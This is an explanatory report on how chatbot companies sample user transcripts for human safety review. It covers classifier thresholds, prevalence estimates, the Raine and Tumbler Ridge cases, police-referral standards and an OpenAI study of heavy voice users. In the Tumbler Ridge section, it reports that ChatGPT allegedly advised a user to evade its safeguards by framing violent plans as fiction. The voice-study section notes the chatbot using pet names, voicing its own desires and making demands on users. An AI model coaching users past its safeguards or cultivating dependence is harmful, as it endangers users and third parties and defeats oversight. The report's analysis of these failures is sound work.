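# Sampling chatbot transcripts for human safety review

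## Why human reviewers read only a small share of chats

Companies that run AI chatbots store transcripts of users' conversations. In a safety review, a trained person reads a transcript and decides whether it shows harm or a breach of the company's rules. There are far too many transcripts for people to read them all. OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that more than 900 million people used its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week. A company therefore has to choose which transcripts to review, and how it chooses determines which harms its staff can act on and whose private conversations a stranger reads.

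### Who reads, and what they can decide

A chat usually reaches a safety reviewer because software flagged it. The software, called a classifier, scores a message or a whole conversation for how likely it is to be harmful and flags anything above a set threshold. Accounts can also be flagged. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI wrote that trained staff assess flagged material in context and can dismiss it, pass it on for closer investigation or ban the user. OpenAI also wrote that it notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible threat to other people.

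OpenAI has handled self-harm cases differently. When it published *Helping people when they need it most* in 2025, it was not referring these cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Since May 2026, adult users have been able to name a friend or relative whom the company may alert. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that a small team would review every case before sending an alert, and aimed to do so in under an hour.

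People also read chats for reasons other than safety. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation attached. The contractors summarise what they think the user wanted and then rate several candidate replies, which helps OpenAI improve the chatbot's answers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. The OpenAI contractors are instructed to escalate tasks with possible safety concerns, so a dangerous chat can reach safety staff this way. But grading replies for warmth and accuracy is a different job from safety review, so counting everyone who reads chats would badly overstate how many people are looking for harm.

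### Why most chats go unread

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an Anthropic system that summarises chats in bulk, describes the obstacles a company faces in reviewing them. Users put sensitive personal and business information into their chats, the reading is repetitive and may be distressing, and the millions of messages sent each day are more than any human team could sensibly analyse. Even a company with unlimited staff would have reason to leave most chats unread, because most of the extra reading would intrude on the privacy of users who had done nothing wrong.

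Staff can fall behind even on the material that most needs reading. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a "tiny group" with millions of ChatGPT messages to go through could not keep up with the disturbing content. OpenAI's own descriptions differ slightly on how much gets read. Its 2026 post on community safety says trained personnel assess whatever the systems flag, while its *Transparency & content moderation* says the team "may review flagged content", which doesn't guarantee that a person will read a flagged chat.

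Reviewers also miss problems they haven't been asked to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company did not see how many disturbing conversations there were, and more reviewers doing the same searches would not have helped much.

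### Finding harm and measuring it

A company may sample transcripts to find harmful cases that somebody can act on, for example by banning an account or alerting a relative. This kind of sample should have a high yield, meaning many harmful transcripts for a given amount of reviewing. A company may instead want to measure prevalence, the share of all conversations or users that are harmful by a stated definition. For that, the sample has to represent all traffic, including ordinary conversations.

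These purposes require different samples. A reviewer with an hour to decide on a suicide alert has no use for a random handful of homework questions and recipes, but someone checking whether last month's model update made things worse needs those ordinary chats in their true proportion. A sample that is good for finding harm contains a much higher share of harmful chats than the traffic does, so reading its yield as the prevalence would overstate how common harm is.

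To find more problems per chat read, a company can select chats by classifier score, how heavily the person uses the chatbot, conversation length or user reports. It can also have software group similar chats by topic, then have reviewers read chats from the suspicious groups. Or it can select transcripts at random, with equal odds for all or higher odds for the risky ones.

### How rare serious harm is

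How much this matters depends on how rare the harm is. OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) has the most detailed estimates of this from a chatbot company. It covers three areas: psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

| What OpenAI counted | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
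|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Indicators of suicidal intent (defined differently for users and for messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Each row has a written guide, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy. The mental health guide covers psychosis, mania and weaker signals such as isolated delusions, but the published share refers to possible emergencies. Depression has no row of its own because OpenAI considered its most acute form already covered by the suicide work. The emotional reliance guide distinguishes healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that interferes with a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

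The user and message figures in the suicide row use different criteria. The user figure counts people who had a conversation with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The message figure also includes messages with implicit indicators, or with suicidal thoughts but no intent. Dividing one figure by the other therefore would not show how many such messages a suicidal user sends.

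Even a small percentage of users can be a lot of people. OpenAI's chief executive had cited 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure Raicu repeats in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. At that size, the psychosis and mania row represents 560,000 people a week, and each of the other rows represents 1.2 million. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* likewise refers to millions of people. Adding the rows overstates the total, since one person can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. But the suicide row alone would require a large staff. At five minutes per transcript, a reviewer working forty hours a week could read 480. Reading one conversation a week from each of the 1.2 million users in that row would take 2,500 full-time reviewers, even if the classifier raised no false alarms.

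OpenAI called these numbers an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its guides and methods matured and its user population changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable. It also pointed out that because these events are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the reported figure a great deal. This last warning is the most serious because the post gives no margin of error for the shares, no error rates for the detection behind them, and no count of the transcripts that people read to check it. The true shares are probably well under one in a hundred, but the difference between 0.07% and 0.15% is too uncertain to rely on.

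The prevalence figures also come from OpenAI itself. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who led safety-related research at OpenAI until late 2024, as saying that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The subtitle of OpenAI's October post announces a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of what the company wants. This doesn't make the prevalence figures wrong, but it is a reason to want independent estimates.

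The table counts signs of trouble in users, not how often ChatGPT responded badly. For live traffic, the post gives only relative improvements, such as a 65% drop in undesired responses in challenging mental health conversations, with no starting rate to apply them to. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives absolute scores, but only for test sets. On the mental health test, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% between the August and October versions of the model. OpenAI in effect warns against multiplying the remaining 7% by the number of people in the table, because it built the tests around cases that its models were getting wrong, and the error rates do not represent average traffic.

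Experts can disagree about what counts as harmful. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when they judged whether model responses were desirable, so any count of bad transcripts depends partly on who judges them. The three areas also leave out planned violence and fraud, for which the post has no figures.

OpenAI's February 2026 update gave the larger user count but no new estimate of how common these conversations are. A later OpenAI post reports that safe-response performance on the GPT-5.5 Instant model improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Those figures measure how the model answers, not whether such conversations have become more common since October 2025.

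### A worked example: 1,000 harmful chats in a million

In a hypothetical case, a company holds 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. This prevalence of 0.1% is similar to the shares of users in OpenAI's table. The company's reviewers have time to read 1,000 transcripts.

If reviewers draw a sample at random from all chats, they find about one harmful conversation on average. In roughly 37% of such samples, they find none.

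Suppose instead that a classifier scores every conversation first. It catches 80% of the harmful ones, a share called its recall, and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Because there are so many harmless conversations, even 2% of them is a large number.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 979,020 | 979,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

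Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, which here is 800 out of 20,780, or 3.85%. If reviewers draw their 1,000 transcripts at random from those flagged, they find about 38 harmful conversations, compared with one in a draw from all traffic. The other 960 or so are harmless. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where a very good test can still pick out more healthy people than sick ones if only one person in 10,000 is ill.

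If the company lowers the threshold so that recall rises to 95% and the share of harmless chats wrongly flagged rises to 10%, the flagged pile grows to 100,850 chats and precision falls to 0.94%. The classifier now misses only 50 harmful chats, but the reviewers, who still have time to read only 1,000, find about nine harmful ones instead of 38. A lower threshold therefore helps only if the company also hires more reviewers or finds a better way to choose which flagged chats they read.

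The sample with 38 harmful transcripts in 1,000 is misleading as a measure of prevalence. It would suggest that the company had about 38,000 harmful conversations in a million, when it has 1,000. The random sample doesn't have this bias, but it is very imprecise. One harmful transcript in 1,000 gives the correct estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, or from 25 to more than 5,500 harmful conversations in a million.

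Statisticians usually correct for uneven samples with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each reviewed transcript as one divided by its inclusion probability, the chance that it would be drawn for review. In the original flagged pile, the sample included 1,000 of 20,780 transcripts, so that chance is about 4.8%. Each harmful transcript found therefore counts as about 21, and the 38 found give an estimate of roughly 800, which is valid for the flagged pile. Weighting can't correct for the conversations below the threshold, because their inclusion probability is zero.

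Reviewers would miss the 200 unflagged harmful conversations even if they read all 20,780 flagged ones, which is nearly 21 times their capacity. They also would not know that the number was 200, because the 80% recall is an assumption in this invented example. A real company has to estimate recall, which requires someone to read chats that the classifier did not flag.

One way is to reserve part of the review budget for transcripts drawn at random, whatever their score. Another is to divide the traffic into strata, groups of transcripts with similar risk, and draw a set number from each. Both require many reviews when harm is this rare. Below the threshold, about one conversation in 4,900 is harmful, so reviewers who spent their entire budget of 1,000 reviews there would find no harmful conversations about four times in five. That result would fit a classifier that had missed 200 harmful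 conversations about as well as one that had missed none. At the usual 95% confidence level, it could not rule out that the classifier had missed nearly 3,000.

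## Classifier scores: the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases

In practice, a classifier's flag starts a process with several stages, and a dangerous chat can drop out at any of them. Two groups of lawsuits against OpenAI involve chats that the plaintiffs say its software flagged. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that the software flagged hundreds of his messages. In the other case, OpenAI staff read the chats of a teenager in British Columbia, argued over whether to tell the police, and banned her account about eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge.

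### From a flag to a ban or a police report

Software does the first search in the process OpenAI described in April 2026. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known harmful material. They analyse how people behave on the service as well as what they write, so a classifier score is one signal among several.

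A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI includes this step because software can pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. The reviewer judges both whether the user broke the rules and whether the user might commit violence. These judgments can differ, since a user who demands a gory revenge scene may break a rule without threatening anyone, and someone planning an attack may calmly ask when a school opens, which breaks no rule.

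If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate it more deeply and assess the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI reserves this stage for a limited number of cases, and it notifies the police only when staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people. The threshold for a ban is lower. Once staff decide that a user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, may close the user's other accounts, and tries to detect new ones. Users can appeal. Most bans are known only to OpenAI and the user, not to the user's family or the local police.

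OpenAI's description leaves out the scores at which its software raises a flag, the number of reviewers, and the share of flags they dismiss. Outsiders therefore can't calculate precision or recall for any stage of the process.

### Different rules for self-harm and for threats to others

In August 2025, OpenAI described human review only for users planning to harm others. For self-harm, it described automatic measures in which ChatGPT steered the user towards a crisis line and classifiers blocked replies that went against the model's safety training. A high self-harm score could thus change what the user saw without any employee learning about it. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of a message and failed to block content they should have blocked.

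Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) contrasted OpenAI's policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police with a human therapist's duty to report a patient in danger. The comparison is partly fair, but a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before deciding, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only text.

OpenAI changed its rules for teenagers first. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, it promised to try to contact the parents of an under-18 user with suicidal thoughts and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, to contact the authorities. It introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that human reviewers would decide whether to alert parents, and that alerts would probably arrive hours after the flag. The alerts work only if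 a parent and teenager have linked their accounts.

OpenAI did not offer adults Trusted Contact, which alerts a chosen friend or relative, until May 2026. The person chosen has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. If a reviewer approves the alert, OpenAI gives the contact the general reason for concern but no part of the transcript. OpenAI sends no such alert for adults who never enrolled, whatever the classifier score. Its April 2026 description still mentions police reports only for harm to others.

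OpenAI's process for referring threats against others has stayed much the same, but its standard for referral has changed. In 2025 it wrote that it "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. By early 2026 it had loosened its criteria so that staff could refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. It had also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases.

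### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes their complaint's passages on OpenAI's monitoring. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about suicide. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times.

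The family's lawyers also allege that OpenAI's software recognised injuries in photographs Adam uploaded in March and early April, but that the company's moderation tool scored his last image 0% for self-harm risk. He uploaded that image, which showed preparations for his suicide, on the day he died.

The weekly figures and the total of 377 flags don't fit a steady rise. A straight-line increase from two or three flags a week at the start of December to 20 a week on 11 April would produce only a little over 200. Either some weeks had far more than 20 flags, or the software flagged many messages before December. The timing of the flags determines how early a reviewer could have noticed the change.

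Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats shows it did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also said Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors that began several years before he used it.

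OpenAI's reply is mainly about what caused his death. It arguably helps the parents on a separate question, whether his record should have brought his chats to a human reviewer. If ChatGPT did direct him to seek help more than 100 times, those referrals were another signal OpenAI could have counted, besides the classifier scores.

### Scoring messages or accounts

A company has to decide whether to send reviewers the messages with the highest scores, the accounts with the most flags, or the accounts where flags are rising fastest. If the complaint's figures are right, Adam's ranking under these rules would have changed greatly from one week to the next.

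| Ranking rule | What it would use from the alleged record | Where he would rank |
|---|---|---|
| Any single message above 90% | 23 of the 377 flagged messages | High in a week with such a message, absent in a week without one |
| Flags per account each week | Two or three in December, more than 20 in April | Low in December, much higher by April |
| Growth in an account's weekly flags | A rise of roughly seven to ten times in about four months | High once the rise began, even while the count was modest |
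| Score of the latest upload | 0% for the final image | At the bottom on the day he died |

A high per-message threshold works for a user who states a plan once in plain words, but a user whose messages all score 60% never enters the review queue, however many they send. The score measures the classifier's confidence that a message contains self-harm content, not how much danger the user is in, so a nurse describing a patient or a student summarising a novel can also score high.

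Counting flags by account picks up persistent users, but it also tends to select people because they write a lot. Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and the errors are independent. A user who sends 20 harmless messages has a 2% chance of at least one false flag, while a user who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. Dividing each account's flags by its number of messages corrects for this, but it can hide someone like Adam, whose homework questions would have lowered the flagged share of his messages.

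Adding scores together can also mislead, because errors within one account are rarely independent. If ten messages each had an independent 50% chance of showing real distress, the chance that at least one did would be 99.9%. But a classifier that mistakes a crime writer's first chapter for a threat will probably make the same mistake with the next nine, so ten flags on one account can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

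A rule based on growth could have flagged Adam's case earliest, since it compares a user's flag count with his own earlier count. It is also the noisiest rule when counts are small, because going from one flag to three triples the count. And it would miss someone who had been in a bad state since signing up.

A sensible design would probably combine the rules, so that either one extremely high score or a sustained rise would send the account to a reviewer, who would then see all its flags together. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to look at patterns over time, but only after something has been flagged. OpenAI has not made public how its software weighs a whole account before then.

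OpenAI had found ChatGPT's safeguards less reliable in long chats, and has since done more to help the chatbot connect messages. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In tests on long single conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These changes affect how ChatGPT answers, and OpenAI does not describe using the summaries to choose chats for human review. They could be used that way, but staff would then be choosing whose chats to read from a running record of users' most troubling moments.

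### Tumbler Ridge

Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's software flagged the account. The reason was "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the later lawsuits, quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

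The account then went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether Van Rootselaar had broken the usage rules and whether to refer her to the police. About a dozen employees debated what to do. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, repeats a Wall Street Journal report that some of them saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's standard of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account without notifying anyone.

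Canadian police had information about Van Rootselaar that OpenAI's reviewers could not have found in her chats. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that officers had dealt with her several times before the attack and had apprehended her more than once under the province's Mental Health Act. With a referral, police could have checked the chats against that history. No one can say whether they would have acted on the referral, or whether acting would have prevented the attack.

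On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, and it gave the details to the police.

In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, defended the original decision on the basis of what staff could see in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). But OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria some months before the letter, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account under the new criteria.

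O'Leary also committed OpenAI to keep strengthening the referral criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and point users in distress to local help. The company would also get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software detects possible violent activity.

The letter does not promise to review accounts that OpenAI banned under the old criteria, which seems like a significant omission. If OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's account to the police under the new criteria, it might have referred other banned accounts too. Staff had already read those chats once, so reviewing the borderline bans would take far less work than a new search of all traffic.

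### Failing to select a chat and failing to act on it

The two cases are easy to lump together as warnings that OpenAI ignored, but the chats dropped out of the process at different points.

| Account | Did software flag it? | Did a person read it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's | Yes, 377 messages, as his parents allege | Not established by the flag counts | Directions to seek help within the chat, according to OpenAI |
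| Van Rootselaar's first | Yes | Yes | A ban, with no police referral |
| Van Rootselaar's second | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | OpenAI learned that it was hers only after the attack |

The software picked Van Rootselaar's first account out of hundreds of millions, and trained people read it months before the attack, so a more sensitive classifier would not have helped at that stage. If anything failed, it was the decision about when a worrying account justifies a call to the police.

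The second account was a different failure. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it didn't detect her. Every method that scores accounts has trouble with returning users, because a new account has no history. Even after dozens of flags and a ban, a user's counts and trends start again from zero. Unless the company can connect the accounts, a ban may make a dangerous user harder to find.

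In the Raine case, the software allegedly flagged Adam's messages, but the flag counts don't show whether any employee read them. OpenAI's public description at the time included no process for sending self-harm flags to a reviewer, and for a period its investigators did not look for signs of distress. If no one read Adam's chats, it was most likely because OpenAI had no review queue for them, and changing the score threshold would not have fixed that.

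### What happens when a company lowers a threshold

OpenAI could catch more real cases by lowering the classifier score that sends a chat to a reviewer, or by relaxing the standard that reviewers apply before they contact the police. Either change would also produce more false alarms, but the two changes would harm different people.

The main drawbacks of lowering the score threshold are the extra time reviewers spend and the loss of privacy for users. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the lower threshold added about 533 harmless chats to the review queue for every extra harmful one, so an urgent case may wait behind hundreds of false alarms.

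The effect of lowering the threshold also depends on whether the queue lists messages or accounts. By the complaint's figures, lowering a message threshold from 90% to 50% would have raised Adam's entries from 23 to 181 without adding a new person. In a queue of accounts, he would have remained a single entry, but the lower threshold might have brought him to a reviewer sooner.

A looser standard for police reports burdens people outside the company. Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts in a year for violent content, and five of those users would go on to attack someone. With a strict standard, staff refer 50 accounts, including one of the five. With a looser one, they refer 1,000, including four of the five. The looser standard gives the police a chance to stop three more attacks, but staff also report 947 more people who would have hurt nobody. Precision, the share of referred users who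 would attack someone, falls from 2% to 0.4%.

Whether that trade is worth making depends heavily on what the police do next. Checking existing records does little harm to an innocent user and would have found Van Rootselaar's history, but sending armed officers to the door of someone who was writing a thriller could do serious harm. After the shooting, OpenAI similarly defended its policy of reporting only imminent risks by saying that broader alerts could cause unintended harm.

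Privacy objections came earlier. After OpenAI described its review process in August 2025, the German technology site heise online asked the company whether it was scanning every conversation (*OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*). Software can't find unreported threats without some automatic scanning. With a lower threshold, human reviewers see more of the scanned chats, and a looser referral standard means more of them go to the authorities. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users* raises the questions of what data OpenAI could give the authorities and how accurate its warnings would be.

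People with suicidal thoughts may also stop confiding in ChatGPT if they expect a visit from the police, and then neither the chatbot nor a reviewer can point them to help. This is a good reason to treat self-harm differently from threats to others and to let users choose who hears about it, but a weaker reason to leave self-harm flags unread.

By changing its referral standard after Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI more or less conceded that the old one was too strict. But the case involves only one account, which staff debated and which preceded an attack. It is unknown how many similar accounts staff debated, banned and never heard of again. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many false alarms the new standard produces.

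OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments between January and June 2026, and 126,597 reports OpenAI made to the US clearing house for child exploitation material. It gives no comparable count of users OpenAI reported for planned violence. Publishing that count, with the share of reports that the police found worth pursuing, would do a lot to settle the argument.

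### The lawsuits and Canada's response up to December 2026

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in Northern California. Students and staff of the school filed 30 more in September 2026. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) reports that the new plaintiffs want damages, measures to prevent another attack, and all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision not to inform the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

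OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that they raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Days later, the province announced that it would sue OpenAI in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). Altman had written to the town in the spring to say he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police.

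On 3 December 2026, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release, on 8 December, of Van Rootselaar's chats with ChatGPT, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried to keep the chats sealed, citing the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law, and a US law that protects electronic communications. Corley found these arguments insufficient, noting that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy and that the press had already made much of the material public.

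The logs should let outsiders compare what Van Rootselaar wrote with what OpenAI's staff concluded from it. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. If so, a reviewer would have had to tell a disguised plan from the violent fiction that many harmless users write, which could be hard.

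Lawsuits over self-harm have also continued. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and establish crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step and said its effect would depend on how the details worked out. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province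 wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

The federal government has also had to consider privacy. In October it tabled a statement on how the bill might affect constitutional rights. The statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights at issue.

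## Usage volume: OpenAI's study of heavy voice users

A company can also choose whose chats to review by how much people use the chatbot. It can measure this by counting messages, without using software to classify what anyone wrote. This method assumes that someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day is more likely to depend on it, or to be in trouble, than someone who asks for a recipe once a week.

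OpenAI tested part of this assumption in late 2024. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of voice users. It also reported on a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The research was about emotional use of ChatGPT, not safety review, but a company that wanted to review its heaviest users would probably draw up a similar list.

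### How OpenAI picked heavy users

Each day, the researchers listed the 1,000 people who had sent the most Advanced Voice Mode messages. New people joined the list daily and stayed in the study until it ended, so one very busy day was enough to be included. Once someone joined, software classified the text transcripts of all that person's voice conversations from then on.

As Phang and colleagues acknowledge, users entered the study only after using voice mode a great deal, which may bias what the researchers saw. The delay is more serious for a safety team using this method, because the team would learn nothing about the weeks when someone's use was climbing.

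The software consisted of 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answered about a conversation. Five were broad, covering loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 checked for narrower emotional cues, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot calling the user "honey", and ran only when a related broad classifier was positive. The software made about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, or roughly a dozen each. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) refers to nearly 40 million "interactions", a figure that seems to count classifications, not conversations.

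No person read the conversations, and the study kept only the labels. This protected users' privacy, but it meant that nobody checked the labels against the live conversations. The researchers had tried each classifier on a small set of internal examples, and the labels broadly agreed with users' answers to a survey. These checks offer some reassurance, but they don't measure the classifiers' precision or recall.

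### Where the emotional cues were

Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the randomly chosen voice users did, and some classifiers more than twice as often. The paper's examples are the chatbot using pet names, expressing its own desires and making demands on the user. All three concern the chatbot's messages, so a list of heavy users may help a company find strange behaviour by its model as well as users who are struggling.

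The survey showed smaller differences. Among the 4,076 people who answered, heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. OpenAI could show the survey only on the ChatGPT website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so many voice users may never have seen it.

Phang and colleagues then examined about 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each classifier, they ranked these users by the share of their conversations that triggered it. For most classifiers, most users triggered the classifier in very few of their conversations, often less than 1%. Only the top tenth of users triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

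The ranking shows that usage volume is a coarse filter. Even among people who had made the daily top 1,000, a reviewer looking for any one of these cues would find little in the chats of about nine users in ten. Because the ranking is by emotional cues rather than usage, it doesn't show that the very heaviest users were the most emotional.

The researchers also measured whether each heavy user's cues became more or less common over time. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the cues stayed level or became less common for most users and became more common for a small group. A company worried about people getting worse could look for such increases, much as it could have looked for growth in Adam Raine's weekly flags.

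### The 981-person trial

In the trial, 981 of 2,539 recruits completed 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Participants could use the chatbot for longer than the minimum. Most stayed near it, but a few far exceeded it.

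Phang and colleagues divided the participants by total usage time into tenths of about 98 people each. Those who used ChatGPT longer tended to end up socialising less, depending on it more emotionally, and reporting more problematic use, meaning signs of addiction such as loss of control. These changes were statistically significant in the highest tenths. Longer use was also associated with more emotional cues in the conversations.

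The researchers assigned the voice and the topics at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't establish that long use caused the worse outcomes. People who socialised less at the start also used ChatGPT slightly more. In an October 2025 revision of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, their paper on the same trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

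For someone choosing chats for review, the weakness of usage time as a signal matters more than whether it is only a symptom. Its correlation with the change in socialising was −0.217, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change between participants. That is enough to show a pattern across hundreds of people, but a reviewer can infer very little from it about any one of them.

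### Emotional cues are not harm

One of the classifiers looks for affectionate language, and thanking ChatGPT for "being here" is enough to trigger it. It can therefore flag a lonely person who is getting the comfort they wanted and miss a user who plans a fraud without showing emotion. Jesse Van Rootselaar's account drew OpenAI's attention because of violent scenarios over several days, which someone can produce without being a heavy user.

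The study also covers a narrow part of ChatGPT's traffic. In a separate comparison of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers triggered three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text, so the rates for voice users would greatly overstate emotional use in text. The closer analysis covers only people who spoke mainly English. Both studies left out anyone who reported being under 18, a serious gap given that Adam Raine was 16. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users when the paper appeared, less than half what OpenAI reported a year later, so its heaviest users today may be quite different.

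### What later studies add

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. About 32% of those who used AI daily had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. Daily users had about 30% higher odds of such symptoms after adjustment for age, income and similar factors. The survey can't show whether AI use worsens depression or depressed people use more AI.

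A filter that selects only heavy users would leave out many people with symptoms. In the survey's raw counts, only 688 of the 5,485 respondents with at least moderate symptoms used AI daily, or about one in eight. That share would be higher among people whose chats a company holds, because more than half of all respondents had never used AI. Daily users were also more likely than other respondents to be male, young, well paid, Black or Hispanic, so reviewing heavy users would expose these groups' chats more than others'.

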